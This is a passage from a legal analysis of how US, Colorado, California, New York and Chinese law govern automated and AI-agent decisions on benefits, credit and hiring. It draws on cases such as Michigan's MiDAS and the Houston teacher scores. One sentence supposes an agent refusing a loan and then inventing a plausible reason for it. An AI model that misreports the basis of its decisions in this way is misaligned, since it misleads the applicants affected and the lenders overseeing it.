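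In Canada the officer's click changes little, because the directive also covers systems that only make recommendations to an officer. The department must still complete the questionnaire and, at levels II to IV, explain refusals to clients. At levels III and IV, the click would formally meet the April 2023 requirement that a person make the final decision, which is probably why the later draft added a check for accuracy.

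The platform rules also make it harder in practice for a manager to approve an agent's recommendation without reading it. Each platform must name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. If a courier asks why their account was closed and the contact person can only read out the agent's summary, the courier has good evidence that no human made the decision.

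## United States laws on automated decisions by government

The United States has no general statute on automated decisions by public bodies. The oldest constraint on these decisions is due process, a constitutional guarantee that has bound the federal government since 1791 and the states, including their school districts, since 1868. Before a public body takes away someone's liberty or property, it must normally give notice, reasons and a fair chance to be heard. These duties apply whether an official, a scoring program or an AI agent makes the decision.

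Under the Due Process Clause, property includes a benefit that the law entitles a person to receive, and a job that the employer may end only for good cause. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. Since then, courts have weighed what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and the burden a better procedure would place on the government. The risk of mistakes is easier to measure for software than for officials, because the same software fault affects thousands of files.

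### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020, available on Justia), a federal judge wrote that the program flagged a claimant, sent a questionnaire, used logic trees to make a finding, issued a notice and started collecting the money from wages and tax refunds. Staff could handle some of these steps but did not have to.

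According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), one rule treated claimants as fraudsters if they reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something. A waitress who worked in January, lost her job and truthfully reported no income in February would have met this test. The agency sent the questionnaires to claimants' online accounts without explaining the suspicion, and people who had found work had little reason to log in. The mistake in the income rule was similar to the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

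The penalty was 400 percent, according to Gilman in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, so a person with a supposed overpayment of $2,000 was charged a further $8,000. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93 percent of those the state had so far reviewed were wrong. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases, reversed about 44,000 and promised $20.8 million in refunds, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). It reversed 85 percent of the findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of those in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, but staff still took part in thousands of false accusations.

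The federal appeals court for the region held in 2019 that claimants who lost property without adequate notice or a prior hearing had a valid due process claim. In a separate federal suit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had already agreed to reforms, which its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes. Trained staff review every potential fraud case, and the agency also sends notices by post and does not collect money while an appeal is pending. Employers' wage records must also let the agency match earnings to a particular week, which addresses the fault in the waitress's case.

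Compensation took much longer. A state court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, almost nine years after the suit began (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). It covers about 3,000 of the some 40,000 people the agency had wrongly accused, and works out to roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

### A score that nobody could check

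Due process also limits a public body's use of software that it does not understand. Starting in 2011, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardized tests with the state average. SAS kept the algorithm secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

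Teachers could not recalculate their scores, and neither could their expert witness, who had far better access to the code than any teacher. The district would not correct a single wrong score because it would have to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for every teacher, which might change everyone else's score.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' due process claim go forward in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The school district had argued that the score was only "one factor" at a dismissal hearing. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the school district itself used to define ineffective teachers.

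The judge rejected the teachers' other claims. A public body may rationally use an imprecise tool, so the teachers could not win by showing that the score measured teaching badly. His remedy was for the district to give up the policy, and he let SAS keep its algorithm secret. The CJEU, by contrast, has judges weigh a company's secrets against the person's right to an explanation. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot independently test, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT.

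This was one trial judge's ruling before a full trial, so it does not bind other courts. Wisconsin's highest court accepted a secret algorithm in 2016, in a case where a judge consulted a computerized risk score in sentencing but did not let it determine the sentence. The two rulings differ partly because Houston's written policy showed how much its score mattered. An agency that leaves no such evidence would be harder to challenge.

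Smith's reasoning is hard to satisfy with an agent built on a language model. A person with the formula and the data can recalculate a score, but an agent may take different steps on a second run. The agency's best response is to base each decision on facts that the person can dispute without knowing anything about the model. If Agent B's letter cites wages of $900 from a warehouse in March, the claimant can prove that she never worked there, but she has no specific fact to dispute if the agent suspended her payment because her bank statements looked suspicious overall.

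### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records each person's needs, and software calculates the budget from them. For one woman, the calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

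The state began building this tool with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733. Many of the others were incomplete or clearly wrong, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. State officials expected the tool to set too low a budget for 10 to 15 percent of participants. Before the state abolished reconsideration, staff reviewed budgets on request and raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. That figure overstates the tool's general error rate because people with low budgets were the most likely to ask for a review.

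In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of property. He ordered the state to plan regular tests of its accuracy, define in writing the "health and safety" standard used to decide appeals, and give reasons when it refused an increase. Before confirming a cut, the state also had to find each participant a competent person committed to helping with the appeal. He also required access to the assessor's scoring booklet, which the state had kept out of hearings because a publisher held the copyright.

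Idaho therefore had to improve its tool, whereas Houston only had to stop using a score that teachers could not check. Under an order like Winmill's, an agency using an AI agent would have to measure how often the agent is wrong, and measure it again after every change of model. Winmill also ordered Idaho to restore $30 million in funding, according to Inlander's *Federal judge rules that Idaho department made 'arbitrary' cuts to disability funding* (2016). Courts are slow to secure improvements to such tools. The Idaho suit began in 2012, and the court was still appointing a special master to speed it up in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

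The home-care dispute in Arkansas was mainly about how the state had adopted its algorithm. Nurses used to assess how many hours of care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, and recipients alleged that it cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours of care a week to about 32. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts.

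In May 2018 a judge barred the algorithm because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The state passed an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The judge held the department in contempt, but the supreme court overturned that finding five to two, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state later adopted a new rule with proper notice, the judge lifted his order, and the supreme court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot, according to Justia.

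Arkansas could not return to nurses' judgment in the meantime. Federal Medicaid officials had approved only the algorithm, and one wrote that the state "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The reason was presumably that two nurses may give the same patient different hours.

Under the Arkansas ruling, if an agent's written instructions determine how much care everyone receives, they look like a rule that the office must publish before using it. But the supplier can replace the underlying model without changing those instructions, and the same patient may then receive fewer hours of care. This raises the question of whether the office must also publish a change of model.

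### What state statutes add

Due process helps people after a public body acts against them, or shortly before. State statutes mostly impose duties earlier, when an agency acquires or starts using a system. The table compares eight states.

| State | Law | Main demands on public bodies | Covers advice to a caseworker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Act 132 (2022) | Inventory of automated decision systems | Yes |
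| Connecticut | Public Act 23-16 (2023) | Inventory of AI systems; impact assessment before use | Yes |
| California | AB 302 (2023) | Inventory of high-risk systems | Yes, if the decision is significant |
| Maryland | SB 818 (2024) | Inventory and impact assessment of high-risk AI | Yes, if the output is a basis for the decision |
| New York | LOADinG Act (2024), amended in 2025 and 2026 | AI inventory; lists of employment tools; protection of public employees' work | Inventory: yes. Lists: employment only |
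| Montana | HB 178 (2025) | Human review; disclosure; bans on manipulation and some surveillance | Yes |
| Kentucky | SB 4 (2025) | Register of generative and high-risk AI; disclosure | Yes |
| Texas | HB 149 and SB 1964 (2025) | Inventory; assessments; disclosure; bans on social scoring and some biometric identification | Only if the advice controls the outcome |

An inventory alone does not restrict what an agency does. Connecticut's law is stricter because an agency may not start using an AI system until it has assessed whether the system will cause unlawful discrimination. But this assessment does not cover errors that affect all groups equally, so MiDAS might have passed it if it had accused people of every race at the same rate.

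Of the eight, only Montana now requires a person to review AI decisions and recommendations that affect people's rights or privileges. The reviewer must hold a responsible position, but the law does not say how carefully they must check. Texas bans social scoring, defined as rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly for it. The ban does not affect an agent that checks wages against a benefit claim.

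### New York's narrower LOADinG Act

New York initially went furthest. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems without meaningful human review in public assistance, or wherever the systems materially affected people's rights. It also required impact assessments. On 14 February 2025, Hochul signed amendments that removed both requirements, the law newsletter Byte Back reported.

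The legislature tried again with a broader act, which Hochul approved on 19 December 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). The act required impact assessments and covered local government. She signed its repeal on 13 February 2026. Under the replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026), cities, school districts and public universities are to list their employment tools online "to the extent feasible".

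New York's legislature has narrowed its definition of automated decision-making software. The act of December 2025 covered any software that used algorithms or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making" (Public.Law, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501*, 2026). It would have covered an agent that only drafts recommendations, because a recommendation supports a decision. The definition now in force covers software that uses "algorithms, computational models, or artificial intelligence techniques" to "materially automate or replace human decision-making regarding employment" (Public.Law, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 401*).

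An agent built on a language model clearly uses AI techniques, so whether this definition covers it depends on what the agency uses it for. If a state agency used Agent A to rank job applicants and mark some for rejection, the agent would very probably materially automate hiring, and the agency would have to list it. Agent B falls outside the definition, however much it decides, because it handles benefits rather than employment.

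New York's separate AI inventory does cover Agent B. The definition in the New York State Senate's *A. 433* names large language models and includes systems that would "meaningfully influence the outcome" of decisions on eligibility for benefits. But it excludes "basic automation" and rule-based programs in which fixed triggers start predetermined actions. A program like MiDAS, which uses logic trees, could arguably be left out of the inventory, while a more capable agent doing the same job would be included.

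The amended act contains one rule that could block an agent. Until July 2028, the use of AI may not result in the transfer of existing duties from state employees to an AI system. If caseworkers now decide whether to suspend a payment, handing that decision to Agent B looks like such a transfer. The rule protects the caseworkers' jobs, so their union is more likely than a claimant to rely on it.

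### Federal agencies and memorandum M-25-21

Under M-25-21, the White House budget office's memorandum to federal agencies, an AI use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a significant decision about someone's rights or safety. Certain listed uses, including decisions on applications for critical federal benefits, are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency may document why a particular use is not.

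For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance and train the staff who operate it. It must also ensure that people can intervene, offer those affected a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. M-25-21 omits its 2024 predecessor's requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, so a claimant may appeal a refusal without learning that software was involved.

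Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place and document them. Since then, they have had to stop any high-impact use that does not follow them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer may waive a practice if it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt.

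The government may not apply the new deadline strictly, judging by its handling of the earlier rules. Agencies were supposed to meet the 2024 safeguards by December 2024, but the budget office gave them up to a year longer for 206 uses. The new memorandum, M-25-21, replaced those safeguards before the extra time ran out. Each agency's own chief AI officer and the budget office still do the checking, and M-25-21 does not require an outside audit.

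### What the inventories contain and leave out

Federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses. A typical entry describes a system's purpose, output and stage of development, and shows whether the agency considers it high-impact. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

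Readers can rarely tell from the entries how many people a system has refused or how often it was wrong. The lists also omit national security systems, AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors, and state programs, even those the federal government pays for. Michigan's MiDAS system, for example, would not have appeared in a federal inventory, although the state administered unemployment insurance under federal law.

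California's inventory of high-risk automated systems depends heavily on agencies' own answers. The news organization CalMatters reported in 2025 that the state's technology department had surveyed nearly 200 public bodies and found no such systems. Yet at the end of 2020 the state's unemployment department had stopped payments on 1.1 million claims after fraud-scoring software flagged them, and the legislature's budget analyst later concluded that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The statute covers tools that assist human decisions as well as tools that replace them, but an agency can still report nothing if it thinks its staff, rather than its software, make the decisions.

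New York's technology office must publish its list every 30 December, but it may withhold information that would endanger the security of its systems. Agencies must report each system's purpose and uses, and the office decides what else they must report.

### An agent that an agency calls an assistant

Suppose a state benefits office rents Agent B from a software company by the month and describes it as an assistant for caseworkers. The agent compares the records, recommends suspending a payment and drafts the letter, and a caseworker clicks to send it.

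Due process applies in full when an agent is involved, because the office still takes away the payment. The claimant is entitled to notice, reasons and a hearing, whatever the office calls its software. Houston's experience suggests that the office could not safely defend itself by citing the supplier's secrecy or the fact that a caseworker clicked to approve the decision. But the Constitution does not require the office to tell the claimant that an agent was involved, and she has to spot the mistake and contest it in time.

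If the payment is unemployment insurance, guidance from the US Department of Labor also prevents the state from letting software make the determination without human review. The caseworker's click may satisfy this requirement, but staff involvement can do little to prevent errors. In Michigan, cases with some staff involvement still had a 44 percent error rate.

The legal consequences of the same purchase would vary by state. Connecticut would require the office to assess the agent before using it, because its law covers AI that merely informs a decision. Vermont and New York would list the agent, and in New York a union could also object that it had taken over caseworkers' duties. In Montana, the caseworker would probably count, on paper, as the required human reviewer. Kentucky would require the office to disclose that it uses AI in its decisions.

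Calling a system an assistant could matter most in Texas, where the stricter duties in SB 1964 apply to AI specifically intended to make important decisions or to be a controlling factor in them. The supplier's brochure and the contract, which both describe an assistant, would be evidence against that intention. An office whose caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation would have a weak argument that the system only assists them, but someone would first have to collect data on how often they accept its recommendations.

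M-25-21 does not apply to a state office. If a federal agency rented the same agent, calling it an assistant should make no difference, since its output can be the principal basis for a decision even if a person signs it. But the agency's own officials would make that judgment. They would also have to follow a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which requires contracts to let the agency monitor the system's performance.

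A rented agent can also change during the contract. If a state compiles its inventory each December and the supplier lets its assistant start sending the letters itself in January, the inventory may describe the assistant as a drafting tool for the next eleven months.

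## Notice, explanation and appeal: Colorado, California and New York City

In Colorado, California and New York City, a private company may use an AI agent to reject people without first showing that it needs to automate the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, starts from a ban and grants exceptions. Under the US laws, the company must give people information and, in some cases, let them ask for a different outcome. These laws therefore work only if people receive the information, understand it and act on it.

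### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after it receives a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is specific enough, but the stated reason must also be true.

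The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, wrote that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give these reasons. That was only guidance, but Regulation B makes no exception for complex software. If an agent refuses a loan and then invents a plausible reason, the lender breaks Regulation B, as it would break the CJEU's rule.

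Regulation B also covers incomplete applications. The lender has 30 days either to refuse the application with reasons or to write to the applicant, say what is missing and set a deadline. If an agent closes a file because it could not confirm the applicant's employer, and does not tell the applicant, the lender is in breach when the 30 days run out.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the credit bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The same duty applies to employers and landlords who reject someone because of a background report. Neither this Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the refusal. But she can sue, and under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act a court can award up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of her losses. That Act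 also protects companies that apply for credit, which Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions do not.

### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and organizations that used them, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawfully worse treatment or results for a group such as women or older people (PPC Land, 2026). Employers would have had to carry out risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews, among other duties, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Developers would also have had 90 days to tell the attorney general after discovering that a system had discriminated or was reasonably likely to, and the penalty would have been $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations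 in new AI bill*.

An employer using Agent A would therefore have had to consider whether the agent was likely to disadvantage women before it rejected anyone. The Act also gave rejected applicants the right to learn the principal reasons for the decision, to correct wrong data, and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 while expressing "reservations" about its effect on innovation. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. KUNC (2026), a Colorado radio station, reports that five other leading Democrats pressed the legislature in 2025 to postpone it, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce it. The legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, and then x.AI sued in April. The bill that replaced the Act had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI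 regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

### What Colorado requires from 1 January 2027

SB 26-189 drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. The table lists its main duties for an organization whose software materially influences a consequential decision.

| Duty | What the organization must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that it uses or will use the technology, and how to learn more | Before use |
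| Explanation | After an adverse outcome, describe the decision, the technology's role and the person's rights | 30 days after the decision |
| Correction | Let the person correct wrong personal data | 45 days, extendable by 45, under the Colorado Privacy Act |
| Human review | Let the person ask someone with authority to reconsider | None in the statute |
| Records | Keep what is reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years after the decision |

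A prominent link on a website is enough for the first notice, which need not describe what the software does.

The explanation is weaker than the one the 2024 Act would have required, because the new statute does not expressly require reasons. A landlord could arguably comply by writing that it declined the application and that its manager relied on a software ranking. The applicant still would not know whether her income, her references or a mistake had put her low in the ranking. She can ask for more, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The landlord may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. A lender may send one letter to comply with both state and federal law if the letter meets both sets of requirements, so someone refused a loan may learn more than someone refused an apartment.

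Agents make the question about sources harder to answer. A lender's agent might check a company register for one applicant and search the web for the next, so a standard paragraph about data sources would be wrong for many applicants. The lender needs to log the sources its agent used for each one.

The right to correction applies to facts but not to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the agent misspelled an employer's name and so recorded the employer as unconfirmed, the applicant can have the record corrected, but she cannot use this right to change the agent's rating of her as likely to leave within a year. Even after a fact is corrected, the refusal stands unless someone reconsiders it.

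Colorado requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A landlord that refuses a tenant on 4 January 2027, for example, has until 3 February to send the explanation, and by then it has probably let the apartment to someone else. It can then argue that a review would not be commercially reasonable. A lender would have a weaker argument, because it can still make the loan in February.

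Insurance and health care, two of the seven fields on Colorado's list, are largely exempt. Insurers subject to the state's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Health plans and hospitals covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except in decisions about employment. A hospital that uses software to decide who qualifies for financial help must still tell patients how the software contributed and how to ask for a review where one is available.

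Individuals cannot sue under the new law, though they can still sue under existing ones, such as the state's anti-discrimination statute. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must first give the organization 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The 60-day requirement expires on 1 January 2030.

### The attorney general's rules and x.AI's lawsuit

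The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. He published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to his *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the draft went well beyond the statute, for instance on who is qualified to review a rejection.

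A second draft followed on 6 October. Under this version, the law presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. The organization can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. If a bank's loan officer agreed with 600 of an agent's refusals in a day, the law would presumptively cover all 600.

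Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often reach the same answer as an accurate tool. He is right about the logic, but a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. The bank is the only party that knows how the officer worked, so it is reasonable to ask the bank to prove that she reached her own conclusion.

The October draft would also require fuller explanations. Organizations would have to identify their data sources by name, such as a particular data broker or former employer, and give people the scores and recommendations about them on request. If another company holds the data, the organization would have 15 days to tell the person which company that is and how to exercise her rights there. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with long chains of suppliers. He also wants the rule on human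 review cut back because, he says, the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. He omits that the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups asked for more time to comply, while EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but this promise is not binding.

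x.AI's lawsuit could delay enforcement further. The company argued that the 2024 Act violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees. In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Y. Chung barred the attorney general from enforcing the Act while the case continued, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order, which also covers any law replacing the Act in the same legislative session, and so covers SB 26-189. The freeze protects violations up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction.

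Accounts differ on x.AI's deadline for making that request. Davis Wright Tremaine puts it at 11 June 2026, four weeks after the new law was signed. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, x.AI agreed to file after the attorney general finished his rules. If Jenner & Block is right, the ruling will probably come in 2027. Organizations would then owe the new duties from 1 January, but the attorney general, who alone can enforce them, could not penalize the earliest violations.

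The suit may also collapse because the court may have little left to decide. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law removes many of the provisions x.AI challenged.

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California's rules cover fewer organizations than Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover a business only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits. A restaurant with 30 employees that screens applicants with Agent A would probably have duties in Denver but not in Los Angeles.

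A covered business must give people a notice before or when it collects the data it plans to use. The notice must describe which categories of information affect the output, what kind of output the system produces, and what role humans play. It must also explain how the business will make decisions about people who opt out.

People can opt out of automated decisions before or after the business starts processing their data. If someone opts out afterward, the business must stop within 15 business days. But a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal, because it creates work only when someone complains, while an opt-out requires a second process for everyone who prefers it. The business must answer an appeal within 45 days, which it can extend to 90.

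A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal in two cases. The first is when it uses software solely to assess a person's ability to perform, in deciding whether to hire or admit them. The second is when the software only allocates work or sets pay. In both cases the software must work for its purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. The business judges this itself, and an applicant has little evidence with which to challenge that judgment.

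The word "solely" could cause problems for an agent that chooses its own questions. If Agent A asks candidates about their salary expectations and marks down those who want more, it is no longer assessing only their ability to do the job. The employer would then have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, but might not notice the change unless it reads the chats.

A rejected applicant can always ask for an explanation, because the hiring exception does not affect the right of access. The business must tell her the system's specific purpose, how it processed her information to produce the output, what the output was and how the business used it. The business has the same 45 days to respond, extendable to 90, and may leave out trade secrets. California requires a fuller explanation than Colorado's statute, but only for people who ask, whereas Colorado requires organizations to send one to everyone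 they turn down.

California's privacy agency has already shown some interest in hiring. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for privacy violations that included failing to tell job applicants about their rights. The case did not involve automated decisions, but a regulator can find this kind of missing notice by looking at a company's website.

### What happened when New York City required disclosure

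New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to disclose their use of automated hiring software since July 2023. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

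The audit compares selection rates. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 25 divided by 40, or 0.63. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city does not forbid employers to use a tool that scores lower, but relies on publishing the results to put pressure on them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students play job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit results from 18 employers (under 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13.

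The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

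A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints to find violations but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

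The findings of the two investigations are connected. Candidates who see no notice do not know that software rejected them, so they do not complain, and a department that waits for complaints finds no violations. An agent would make this worse, because a candidate who has chatted with it may think she had a real interview. The yearly audit is also poorly suited to agents. If the supplier replaces the underlying model two months after the audit, the employer can rely on the old results for another ten months.

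Colorado's law avoids part of this problem because organizations must write to each person they turn down. A journalist or researcher could apply for jobs and count the letters, though a missing letter would still have more than one explanation. The proposed presumption would help more, since an employer could no longer escape the law just by saying its recruiters make the decisions.

### Did Colorado remove paperwork or prevention?

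PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) views the change favorably, as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its effects. Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises companies, calls the abandoned duties burdensome. Supporters can also argue that an impact assessment may sit unread in a company's files, and that existing law still forbids discrimination. SB 26-189 expressly states that using automated technology is no defense.

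EPIC sees the same change as a loss of important safety and testing requirements, because the legislature deleted the duty of care and the duties to run risk programs, assess impacts and report to the attorney general.

EPIC has the better reading of the text, because notices to individuals cannot replace a test of outcomes across thousands of people. Suppose Agent A advances 40 percent of men and 25 percent of women. Every rejected woman could receive a prompt, accurate letter, and none of them could see the difference between the two rates. The employer could find it by comparing the rates, and the 2024 Act's duties would have given it strong reason to do so. SB 26-189 does not require anyone to make that comparison. Most of the rights it gives individuals are also not new, since the 2024 Act already provided for notice, reasons, correction and appeal. The new law's one improvement is a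 30-day limit for explanations.

The practical loss is harder to judge because the 2024 Act never took effect. Its prevention duties covered discrimination, so they would not have applied to an agent's errors if it wrongly refused people at the same rate in every group. Only the attorney general, who had called the Act "really problematic", could have enforced it. New York City's experience suggests that employers publish few tests when they decide for themselves whether the law covers them and the regulator does little checking.

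Enforcement of the new law may be no stronger. For its first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the law would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person would cover every lender, employer, landlord and school in the state that uses such software. Even with a small regulator, people can enforce their rights if they can sue, as refused borrowers can under federal law, but Colorado's law does not let them.

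California kept both approaches, so a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions must give people notice and other rights and complete a risk assessment. Businesses that were already using it this way before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. Other legislators can compare California with Colorado, because many large employers will use the same agents in both states.

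### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Governor Polis supported the ban, while 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force needs a constitutional argument or an existing federal statute that conflicts with the state's rules. The department's first such case was x.AI's suit in Colorado, which it joined on 24 April 2026. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to laws that "force AI models to produce false results" and noted that the 2024 Act exempted algorithms designed to increase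 diversity. These arguments are much weaker against SB 26-189, which requires organizations to explain their decisions but does not regulate the results.

Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new Trump administration proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's law, even though the state had already repealed it.

Congress remains the most serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering laws on AI development. If the final bill keeps that scope, it could pre-empt Colorado's documentation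 duties for developers, but the duties of lenders and employers that only use an agent would have a good chance of surviving.

None of these efforts had displaced Colorado's, California's or New York City's rules by early December 2026. EPIC still argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 29 November 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to persist after November's midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

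If Congress overrode the state laws on using AI, borrowers would keep their federal right to be given reasons. A job applicant whom Agent A rejected based on her own CV would have no comparable federal right, and she might never learn that an agent had read it.

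## Filing before use: China's algorithm and agent rules

Since 1 March 2022, many online services in China have had to report their algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, even if nobody has complained about them. In Colorado and New York City, by contrast, regulators mostly learn about a company's software from the people it has affected. China has also published a national policy on AI agents, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

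### Who must file, and what they file

The 2022 Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, cover five types of algorithm: those that generate content, recommend items to individuals, rank or select items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The last type, which includes software that decides which courier gets a food order, comes closest to a delegated decision.

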